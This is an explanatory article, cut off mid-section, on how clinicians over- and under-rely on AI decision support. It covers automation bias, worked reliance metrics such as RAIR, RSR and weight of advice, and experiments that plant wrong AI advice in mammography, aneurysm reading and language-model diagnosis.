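# Failures in how clinicians use AI decision support, and how they are measured

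## What can go wrong between a clinician and AI advice

AI decision support is software that uses a learned model to give a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score, a warning or a suggested treatment, while the clinician makes the decision. Computerised advice in medicine goes back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, whose logic a user could trace. A learned model instead uses statistical patterns in past data. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI*, their proposed framework for evaluating such systems, that these patterns are often hard to interpret.

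### The main forms

Image readers analyse a scan, a slide or a photograph. In breast screening, for example, the software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. Other image readers sort the queue so urgent scans come up first. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, distinguish these two arrangements, second reader and triage, from a third, "propose and verify", in which the software produces a draft and a human corrects and signs it off.

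Risk scores use data from the electronic health record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses. The system produces a number and often sends an alert when that number crosses a threshold. If the number stays below the threshold, the clinician may see nothing.

Language models comment on cases and notes, answer questions, suggest diagnoses, summarise charts and draft assessments. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one built into the record system of a European university hospital, where clinicians used it mainly to get summaries, find information and draft notes. Others began as reference tools outside the record. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, had about 703,000 active users among US clinicians in June 2026, according to the JAMA study described in TechTarget's *AI-based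 clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Asking a general question about a drug is closer to looking something up than to decision support. The answers come closer to decision support once the software can see the patient's chart, as it will under an agreement that OpenEvidence announced with NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system.

In the United States, the form also affects regulation. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains this in its account of the guidance that the Food and Drug Administration revised in January 2026.

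### Why an accurate model may not improve care

Advice affects a patient only when someone acts on it, and a hypothetical example shows how much of its benefit can be lost at that step. Suppose that a physician working alone would diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a model would diagnose 90 correctly. The model is right about 15 of the 20 patients the physician gets wrong, and wrong about 5 of the 80 the physician gets right. A physician who followed the advice only when it was correct would diagnose 95 patients correctly. One who followed all of it would diagnose 90 correctly. One who rejected the 15 corrections and accepted the 5 errors would diagnose 75 correctly, fewer than without the model, even though the model was 90% accurate in all three cases.

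Advice can also fail before the clinician has considered it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a clinician's guide to AI in practice, lists the ordinary ways: the output comes too late to help, is hard to find in the record, interrupts at a bad moment, appears so often that clinicians stop noticing it, or identifies a risk that nobody can do anything about. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, notes that the same recommendation may help a clinician think, be dismissed, or end the thinking too early, depending on when it appears, how the software frames it, and what else the clinician is dealing with.

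Older instruments, such as laboratory analysers, give the clinician a value to interpret, whereas AI decision support supplies an interpretation. Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this interpretation enters the clinician's deliberation directly. Evaluations should therefore assess the clinician and the software working together.

### Six failures in one constructed case

The following patient is hypothetical. Pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. It can kill quickly, and its symptoms resemble those of pneumonia or a strained chest muscle. Clinicians usually confirm or rule it out with a CT scan using contrast dye. They can't scan every breathless patient, so it matters whom they choose to scan.

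A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with breathlessness and a pain that sharpens when he breathes in. His pulse is 112 and his left calf is swollen. He had a knee replaced at another hospital three weeks ago. He has a pulmonary embolism. The physician has two software tools, a risk score for embolism and a language model that summarises the chart and drafts an assessment. Different things go wrong in different versions of this case.

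*Accepting wrong advice.* In the strict sense, overreliance means abandoning a correct judgment, made before the advice appeared, for advice that is wrong. For example, a physician plans to order a scan but drops it after seeing a low risk score. The score is too low because the patient had an operation elsewhere that is missing from the model's data. More loosely, overreliance means any acceptance of wrong advice, including by a physician who had not yet formed a view.

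*Rejecting correct advice.* Underreliance, in the strict sense, is keeping a wrong first judgment despite correct advice. Here the physician first suspects pneumonia, which is wrong, and the score is correctly high. She closes the warning, as she has closed a dozen false ones this week.

*Ignoring the explanation.* The low score comes with a list of the factors behind it, including "no recent surgery". The physician has seen the scar on the man's knee, so a quick look at the list would expose the error, but she looks only at the score.

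*Losing time.* The physician makes every decision correctly and orders the scan as she had planned, but first she answers a pop-up warning, reads four paragraphs from the language model and compares them with the chart. The scan, and the drug that keeps the clot from growing, come fifteen minutes later than they would have without the software.

*Looking less at the patient's own data.* The physician reads the AI summary instead of the triage nurse's note. The note mentions the man's swollen calf but the summary does not, so she never examines his legs. The swollen calf is displaced patient data, meaning a finding she would have consulted if AI output had not taken its place. She may still order the scan because of his pulse, and then a count of correct decisions would not show that she missed the calf.

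*Copying the reasoning.* The language model writes that an embolism is unlikely because the patient has no risk factors and the pain is consistent with muscle strain. The physician accepts this into her note and signs without weighing any of it. The note now contains a copied rationale, which is AI-written reasoning recorded as the clinician's own with no independent clinical justification behind it. The night physician reads it as a colleague's judgment and sees no reason to reopen the question. Greengrass describes a similar hazard in handover summaries, which can keep the facts but omit the doubts, so that a provisional diagnosis seems more certain as it passes from team to team.

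Using the AI's wording is not itself the fault in that last version. A physician who had examined the man, reached the same view on her own and used the draft to save typing would leave an identical note. She might still be wrong about the embolism, but she would have done the reasoning herself.

### Automation bias, commission and omission

The term "automation bias", used for wrongly accepting automated advice, comes from aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, and psychologists working with NASA studied how this affected the people monitoring the instruments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used "automation bias" for the errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and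 processing". *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits that study, published in 1998, with introducing the phrase.

Automation bias includes two kinds of error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

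In her laboratory experiment, students flew a desktop simulation with gauges, a map and a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that needed a response, and a student who did nothing made an omission error. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. A comparison group flew without the aid, because people also miss events without automation, and only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the aid.

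In the emergency department, a physician who drops the scan because of a wrong low score makes a commission error, while never thinking of embolism because no alert appeared is an omission error. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, so following the aid against them was clearly a mistake. But a physician's evidence, such as the pulse and the swollen calf, can mislead, so it is sometimes better to follow a good model instead. Medical studies therefore need a reference standard, an independent answer against which to judge both the advice and the decision.

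Medicine adopted the terms in stages. Alberdi and colleagues worked on software that marks mammograms. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on health care. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an omission error is missing a prescribing mistake when no alert appears, and a commission error is acting on a clinically incorrect alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applied the idea to machine-learning models and added a concern specific to them. A usually reliable model may keep giving confident output for an unfamiliar kind of patient, and a busy clinician has little reason to question it.

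Human-factors researchers used a separate term, "disuse", for the opposite failure of ignoring automated warnings. Later writers speak of algorithm aversion.

### The behaviour and its possible causes

Overreliance, as defined above, is an observable event in which a clinician follows wrong advice. Automation bias is one proposed reason for it. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that whenever clinicians follow wrong advice, they do so because they trusted the machine too much.

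Trust is a willingness to depend on something, but a person can depend on something without trusting it much. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, lists excessive trust, simple error and a wish to avoid responsibility as possible causes of overreliance. The decision of the physician who dropped the scan would look the same whatever her reason. She may have believed the score, or doubted it but had nine patients waiting. She may have been saving her attention for a sicker patient in the next bay, which she could do without any illusion about the software. Or she may have been persuaded because the language model's assessment was as fluent as a good colleague's. Greengrass warns that fluency is not evidence of correctness, but a physician at the end of a shift may not keep the two separate.

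Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" for a similar reason: it blames the operator before anyone has looked for the cause. They describe errors that involve no complacency. People may rely on a tool they distrust when a case is hard and they have no better source of information. A clinician who knows that the software catches most cancers may reasonably demand stronger signs before acting on an unmarked area. She will then miss a few cancers that she would have caught alone, even though she misses fewer overall. Some accepted errors therefore result from a sensible policy. Counting them as overreliance is still correct, as long as the count is not also treated as a judgment of the clinician.

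Skitka's report also raises the question of whether people who follow a wrong directive never looked at the contrary evidence, or looked and gave it too little weight. In the constructed case, the physician may never have examined the calf, or she may have seen the swelling and let the low score outweigh it. The distinction matters for medicine because the remedies differ. Putting the finding in front of her could help if she had missed it, but would do little if she had seen it and discounted it. Similarly, training in scepticism addresses excess trust, but she would still have the nine patients waiting.

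### Why the failures interact

Checking AI advice takes time, and much of the software's appeal is that it saves time. If a full check takes four minutes and a clinician sees 20 patients with AI advice in a shift, the checks take 80 minutes. According to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce workload, and clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. It is quick to accept advice unread, sign a drafted assessment, or read the summary instead of the chart.

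A remedy for one failure can worsen another. An explanation may help a physician catch a wrong score, but Greengrass points out that a generated explanation also needs checking, which adds to the reading. Requiring clinicians to write down their own judgment before they see the advice protects independent thought, but Alberdi and colleagues caution that the extra step can worsen the time pressure that made people cut their search short. Making a model more sensitive to prevent missed diagnoses usually produces more false alarms. Clinicians then spend time on false alarms and become more likely to dismiss true ones, which can lead to underreliance.

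Copied AI text can also influence later AI output. Once a physician has signed a note containing "no risk factors", a language model that summarises the chart the next morning can draw on the phrase as a physician's statement, and its summary will seem to confirm what another model wrote the day before.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal measures use recorded decisions to calculate rates of over- and underreliance. In experiments, researchers fix the advice in advance, make some of it deliberately wrong, and observe what clinicians decide, often on vignettes (written cases that stand in for real patients). Studies of attention record where clinicians look or click, but not how they interpret what they see. Trials and usage logs from routine care capture delays, dismissed alerts and sometimes patient outcomes, though logs rarely include what the clinician would have decided alone. Auditors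 of patient records can read the wording of a note but have to infer the thinking behind it. Coverage is uneven. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues mapped, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, and researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes.

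## How reliance on advice is defined and calculated

To tell whether advice changed a physician's decision, a researcher has to know what the physician intended before seeing it. For example, two physicians each send a breathless man home without a scan after seeing a risk score for embolism that is wrongly low. The first had planned a scan but dropped it when she saw the score, while the second had never suspected an embolism. Their records look the same, although only the first physician gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice.

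### Four outcomes

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a scheme that uses this information. It applies to decisions with a fixed set of answers, such as a diagnosis, and it takes its procedure from psychology experiments on how people use advice from other people. The participant records a first judgment, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. The researcher marks all three against the reference standard. Since each can be right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations, and four of them are informative about reliance:

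| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

The physician who dropped her planned scan is a case of overreliance, and incorrect self-reliance is underreliance in the strict sense.

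In the remaining four combinations, the first judgment and the advice were both right or both wrong. Suppose a physician plans a scan, sees a high score and orders the scan. Her decision would be the same whether she relied on the score, her own examination or both. The same problem arises with the physician who never suspected an embolism, because she might well have sent the man home without any software. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave these cases out. They also don't count the occasional case in which someone agrees with the AI and then changes the answer, perhaps from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, because they regard that as collaboration rather than reliance.

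Advice can still do harm when it agrees with a physician's wrong impression. A low score, for example, may make her more confident, so that she stops investigating when she might otherwise have rechecked the patient an hour later. The four outcomes cannot capture this harm because her first judgment was already wrong.

### The two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the outcomes in two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgments that the participant corrected when the AI advice was right:

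$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first judgments that the participant kept when the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{overreliance}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives the rate of overreliance in the strict sense, and subtracting RAIR from 1 gives the rate of underreliance. (Anyone looking up the formulas in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) should know that it labels both of them RAIR.)

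### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose a clinician makes a yes/no diagnosis in 200 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Her first judgment is right in 140 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 160.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment right | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| First judgment wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

This example assumes that the clinician keeps her answer in the 124 cases where she and the AI agree. They disagree in the other 76. Only the AI is right in 48 of these, and she switches to its advice in 24 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 24/48, or 50%. Only she is right in the remaining 28, and she keeps her answer in 21 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 21/28, or 75%.

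Her final decision is right in 112 + 24 + 21 = 157 cases, which is 78.5%. She would have been right in 70% without the software, so the advice helped her. But the AI alone would have been right in 80%. If she had chosen the right answer every time she and the AI disagreed, she would have been right in 188 cases, or 94%.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for results in which the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI, the clinician has to save more cases by rejecting wrong advice than she loses by rejecting right advice:

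$$\text{RSR} \times 28 > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times 48$$

Here the left side is 21 and the right side is 24. She falls three cases short, which is the difference between her 157 and the AI's 160.

### What cruder measures show

Researchers who don't record first judgments often measure agreement, which is how often the final decision matches the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on reliance and excluded several that had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or switching. In the worked example, agreement is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. That figure counts 136 right answers and 19 wrong ones together, and in 124 of the 155 matches the clinician had already chosen the same answer before seeing the advice.

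Calculating separate rates for right and wrong advice is an improvement, but the rates can still mislead because they ignore whether the clinician was right to begin with. Her final answer matches wrong advice in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%) and departs from right advice in 24 of 160 (15%), which seems to show serious overreliance and slight underreliance. But she had already made 12 of the 19 errors on her own, and wrong advice changed only 7 of her 28 correct answers (25%). When right advice could have corrected her, she kept her wrong answer in 24 of 48 cases (50%). The 15% is lower because its denominator also includes 112 cases in which she was already right.

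This clinician got 24 diagnoses wrong by rejecting correct advice and 7 by accepting wrong advice, but a hospital that acted on the cruder figures might train its clinicians to be more sceptical of the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet researchers using the conventional definition attribute most of the lost performance to accepting wrong advice.

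### Following more advice without judging it better

A clinician can raise either ratio just by changing how often she follows advice. If she always follows it, her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is 0%, and if she always ignores it, the numbers are reversed. Comparing how often she follows right and wrong advice when it contradicts her shows whether she can tell them apart. In the worked example, she follows right advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 25% of the time, so she has some ability to do this.

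This comparison leads to a less favorable reading of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment than the one they gave. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

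Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning that participants followed right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but because the two rates are so close, participants seem to have been reluctant to switch at all. With highlighting, they followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice about 31% of the time. This is better evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong, though the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

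Other kinds of explanation have moved the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations listing features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. An evaluator who calculated only relative AI reliance would have concluded that the examples helped.

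A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without clear evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

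Suppose the clinician in the 200 cases could not tell when the AI was right and followed it in a random half of the disagreements. She would be right in about 150 cases. If she then began following it every time, she would be right in 160, because the AI is right in most disagreements, but she would be no better at telling when it is wrong.

### Designs with and without a first judgment

Most studies of appropriate reliance ask participants for a judgment before showing them the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential design and 4 showed the advice together with the case; some used both. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the method has mostly been used with people who are not experts in the task.

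Showing the case and the advice together is closer to much of routine care, where the score is already on the screen when the clinician opens the chart, but it does not show what a particular clinician would have decided alone. A randomised comparison group can supply part of that information. For example, equally skilled clinicians might judge the same 200 cases without AI. If they get 12 of the 40 wrong-advice cases wrong, compared with 19 in the group with AI, wrong advice produced a net 7 extra errors. If they make 48 errors on the 160 right-advice cases, compared with 24 in the group with AI, right advice prevented a net 24 errors. Skitka's comparison group in the flight simulator served the same purpose.

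These are net effects, though, so if wrong advice leads some clinicians to abandon a correct answer and others to recheck and correct a mistake, the two partly cancel out. The comparison also can't show which individual decisions the advice changed, which a health service might want to know when reviewing cases with its staff.

Asking people for a judgment before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to assess the advice, and earlier research suggests that this can reduce overreliance. People may also become attached to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this anchoring contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Both effects can make people less likely to follow the advice, so an experiment that records a first judgment may show less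 overreliance, and more underreliance, than the same clinicians would show at work.

The AI may also influence the first judgment. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay participants decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The screening tool they used had two versions, one trained on data with too many dengue cases. During the study, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the tool could influence the estimates people gave before they saw the next piece of advice, so they added a variable to their analysis to track this change over time.

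This complicates measuring reliance in a department that has used a system for years. If clinicians gradually come to judge cases as the software does, they will make its mistakes in their first judgments too. Those cases then count as agreement and are excluded from both ratios. Relative self-reliance could therefore stay the same while clinicians' independent judgment gets worse.

Measures of reliance should also allow for ordinary inconsistency. A radiologist who looks at a difficult image twice may give two different answers without any advice in between. A group that judges every case twice without AI would show how much switching to expect from the second look alone.

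Where collecting a first judgment is impractical, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating it with a statistical model trained on people's unaided decisions on similar cases. They describe both this method and the sequential design as approximations of real behaviour. With either approach, much of the data is of little use for measuring reliance. In the worked example, only 76 of the 200 cases count towards the ratios, and relative self-reliance is calculated from just 28. This affects how many cases an audit needs.

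### Automation bias and algorithmic aversion as ratios

Medical researchers also use a related set of measures from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. Their framework concerns "technological dominance", meaning the influence that an AI system can have on human judgment, and treats automation bias as the negative part of that influence. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, applied it to Swedish physicians and medical students diagnosing ear infections. Two of the measures can be written in terms of the four outcomes:

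$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{overreliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance}}$$

$$\text{detrimental algorithmic aversion} = \frac{\text{incorrect self-reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance}}$$

In the 200-case example, automation bias is 7/21, or 0.33, and detrimental algorithmic aversion is 24/24, or 1. These are relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR) expressed as odds. Automation bias equals (1 − RSR)/RSR, and detrimental algorithmic aversion equals (1 − RAIR)/RAIR.

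An automation bias of 1 means that clinicians lose as many correct judgments as they keep. Researchers usually interpret values above 1 as a sign that the AI is misleading clinicians, but a value below 1 can still mean a great deal of overreliance. The most experienced physicians in the Swedish study had a value of 0.9, which means they gave up nearly half of their correct first judgments when the advice was wrong.

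The framework defines "automation bias" as a ratio of outcomes rather than a psychological tendency. It also calls a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues call the same switch "correct AI reliance". Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check each paper's definitions.

Members of the same research group have since developed further measures of influence. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, to find effects that a simple count of agreement would miss.

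### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

Some advice is a number, and a clinician may move part of the way towards it. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a physician estimates the chance of an embolism at 20%, then sees the software's estimate of 60% and revises hers to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so here too reliance can't be measured when the physician and the software agree.

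Weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. To calculate overreliance from it, a researcher needs a reference standard and must decide how large a shift counts as following the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on ways to improve people's reliance on language models, reported its results at several cut-offs, including 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.01 almost any movement counts as reliance, and at 0.99 only near-complete adoption does. The physician who moved from 20% to 30% would count as relying on the advice at the 0.01 cut-off but not at 0.5 or 0.99.

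In the same experiment, adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain parts of the answer led to fewer weights close to 1, so fewer people adopted the number outright. The apparent size of such an effect can depend on which weights the researcher counts as close to 1, which is a good reason to report the whole range of weights.

### Can it be reasonable to follow advice that turns out wrong?

All of the measures that use a reference standard grade a decision to follow advice by how the case turned out, and some researchers object to this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls it outcome-graded reliance and gives an extreme example. A person who is right 60% of the time receives advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the advice seems plainly sensible, but the usual definition labels that choice inappropriate in the rare case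 where the AI is wrong.

Suppose two patients have identical findings and the same low risk score from an AI, but one turns out to have a clot. If reliance is judged by whether the AI was right, a physician who followed the score both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though she had no way to tell the patients apart. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever one can expect it to do better than the person.

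The 200 cases support the objection. A second clinician who made the same first judgments but could not tell good advice from bad would do best to follow the AI in every disagreement. If she did, she would be right in 160 cases, three more than the first clinician. But her relative self-reliance would be zero, because she would have overrelied on the AI in all 28 possible cases. A hospital that ranked the two by overreliance alone would rank her below the first clinician, even though she was more accurate.

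But the count remains useful because those 28 patients received a wrong diagnosis after a clinician had first made the right one. Even if the clinician followed the best policy available to her, a better interface or an additional test might have distinguished those patients from the rest. Fok and Weld themselves point out that always following the better adviser also limits accuracy to that adviser's. In the example, that limit is 80%, although 94% was possible in principle.

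Guo and colleagues judge the policy separately from luck in individual cases. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. The first clinician did so in 31 of 76 disagreements (41%), making 24 good switches and 7 bad ones. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with two idealised decision-makers. Both make the best possible use of the available information, but the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

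If the information in each case was enough to identify who was right, which is a generous assumption, an ideal decision-maker would be right in 188 cases. One who could follow the AI only 31 times, as the clinician did, would choose 31 of the 48 cases where it helps, keep all 28 correct first judgments, and be right in 171. The clinician was right in 157. She lost 17 cases by following the AI too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 14 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The total is still 31 lost diagnoses, the same as her 24 refused corrections plus her 7 lost correct judgments, but this division makes it easier to identify possible remedies. Telling clinicians how accurate the model is may help if they misjudge its overall reliability. Better displays, or prompts that make them think before accepting advice, may help if they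 fail to use the information about the case in front of them.

Their framework also lets some errors count more than others. A missed embolism is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, but the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues count them equally. The calculation here was easy because it assumed how much a perfect reasoner could have learned from the chart. In real cases nobody knows this exactly, so researchers have to estimate the best attainable score, which may be well below 188.

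Fok and Weld give another reason to report accuracy alongside any reliance score. They imagine two people classifying images into 1,000 categories. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. The AI is only 10% accurate, but its explanations let both people recognise when it is right, and they follow it only then. Both therefore have near-perfect reliance scores, even though one ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%.

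### Value outside the decision to accept or reject

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make a broader criticism of research on clinical AI, including their own earlier studies. They argue that researchers have concentrated on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, and so have overlooked much of what makes software useful or useless to clinicians.

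One of their objections is that clinicians rarely face a single choice between accepting and rejecting advice. An intensive-care physician may adopt one element of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest, or follow more or less of it depending on how urgent the case is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises a related difficulty with language models, whose answers can be partly correct. A drafted assessment might name the right diagnosis but recommend the wrong dose and omit an allergy, and marking the whole text right or wrong would lose most of the important detail.

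Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a study may give the AI a role it will never have in practice. In an experiment, clinicians review a case and then consider a prediction, but in a hospital the same prediction may appear after they have entered the order, when it is no longer needed. Wrong advice that looks harmful in an experiment may also lead to something useful on a ward, such as an extra test or an early follow-up appointment. Some clinicians use AI explanations in ways nobody planned, such as to talk to patients or to justify a decision to colleagues, and reliance ratios would not measure that benefit.

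They would still keep the measures, but they want researchers to use them in more realistic tasks. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of clicking to accept or reject one.

Evaluators can answer much of the criticism by grading what the clinician does instead of whether she repeats the AI's label. A physician who receives a wrong diagnosis but orders the right scan has then made a correct final decision. Evaluators can similarly divide a language model's assessment into its diagnosis, dose and warnings, and score each one where a reference standard exists. The ratios can't measure whether a tool improves conversations with patients, so evaluators have to study that directly. But a tool that clinicians value for those conversations could still lead them to misdiagnoses they would otherwise have avoided, and a survey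 of how useful they find it would not reveal those errors.

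## Experiments on accepting wrong advice

Overreliance can only occur when the advice is wrong, and useful software isn't often wrong. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, each radiologist in a study would have to read about 600 scans to see 12 errors. Researchers therefore usually create the errors themselves.

### The planted-error design

Researchers start with cases whose answers they know, such as old scans from patients with a settled diagnosis. They prepare advice for each case, make some of it deliberately wrong, and tell the clinicians that an AI system produced it, though often no such system exists. The clinicians then decide each case, and the researchers compare their decisions with and without the error.

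Planting errors also helps researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. The cases that a real tool gets wrong are often unusual or poorly documented, and clinicians would make more mistakes on them even without the tool. If researchers randomly assign physicians to see the same X-ray with either right or wrong advice, the X-ray is equally hard for both groups, so a difference in their accuracy can be attributed to the advice.

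What that difference means depends on the comparison:

| Decisions with wrong advice, compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Right advice on the same cases | Harm from wrong advice, plus the lost benefit of right advice |
| No advice on the same cases | Net harm from wrong advice |
| The clinician's own first judgment | Correct judgments abandoned, which is overreliance in the strict sense |
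| The same wrong advice from a colleague | Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine |

The best-known experiments on clinicians compare wrong advice only with right advice, so their headline figures overstate the harm from wrong advice. Suppose physicians would diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice would be 35 points, but wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by only 10 points relative to working alone.

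The rule for counting errors can also inflate the measured rate of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have given the same answer without the AI.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

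Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
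|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated an average of two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

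The drop is very large, but the AI may not have caused all of it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. Radiologists can disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so some would probably have chosen a wrong category without any suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't always change the patient's care, since categories 1 and 2 both describe a benign mammogram.

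A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

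These are commission errors, but omission errors can be as serious. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, but it compared the same readers on the same images.

### A language model with errors in half the cases

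A physician checking a language model's diagnosis has to reason through the case, which takes more work than a radiologist looking again at a marked spot on an image. In the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested how 44 physicians in Pakistan handled such advice. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

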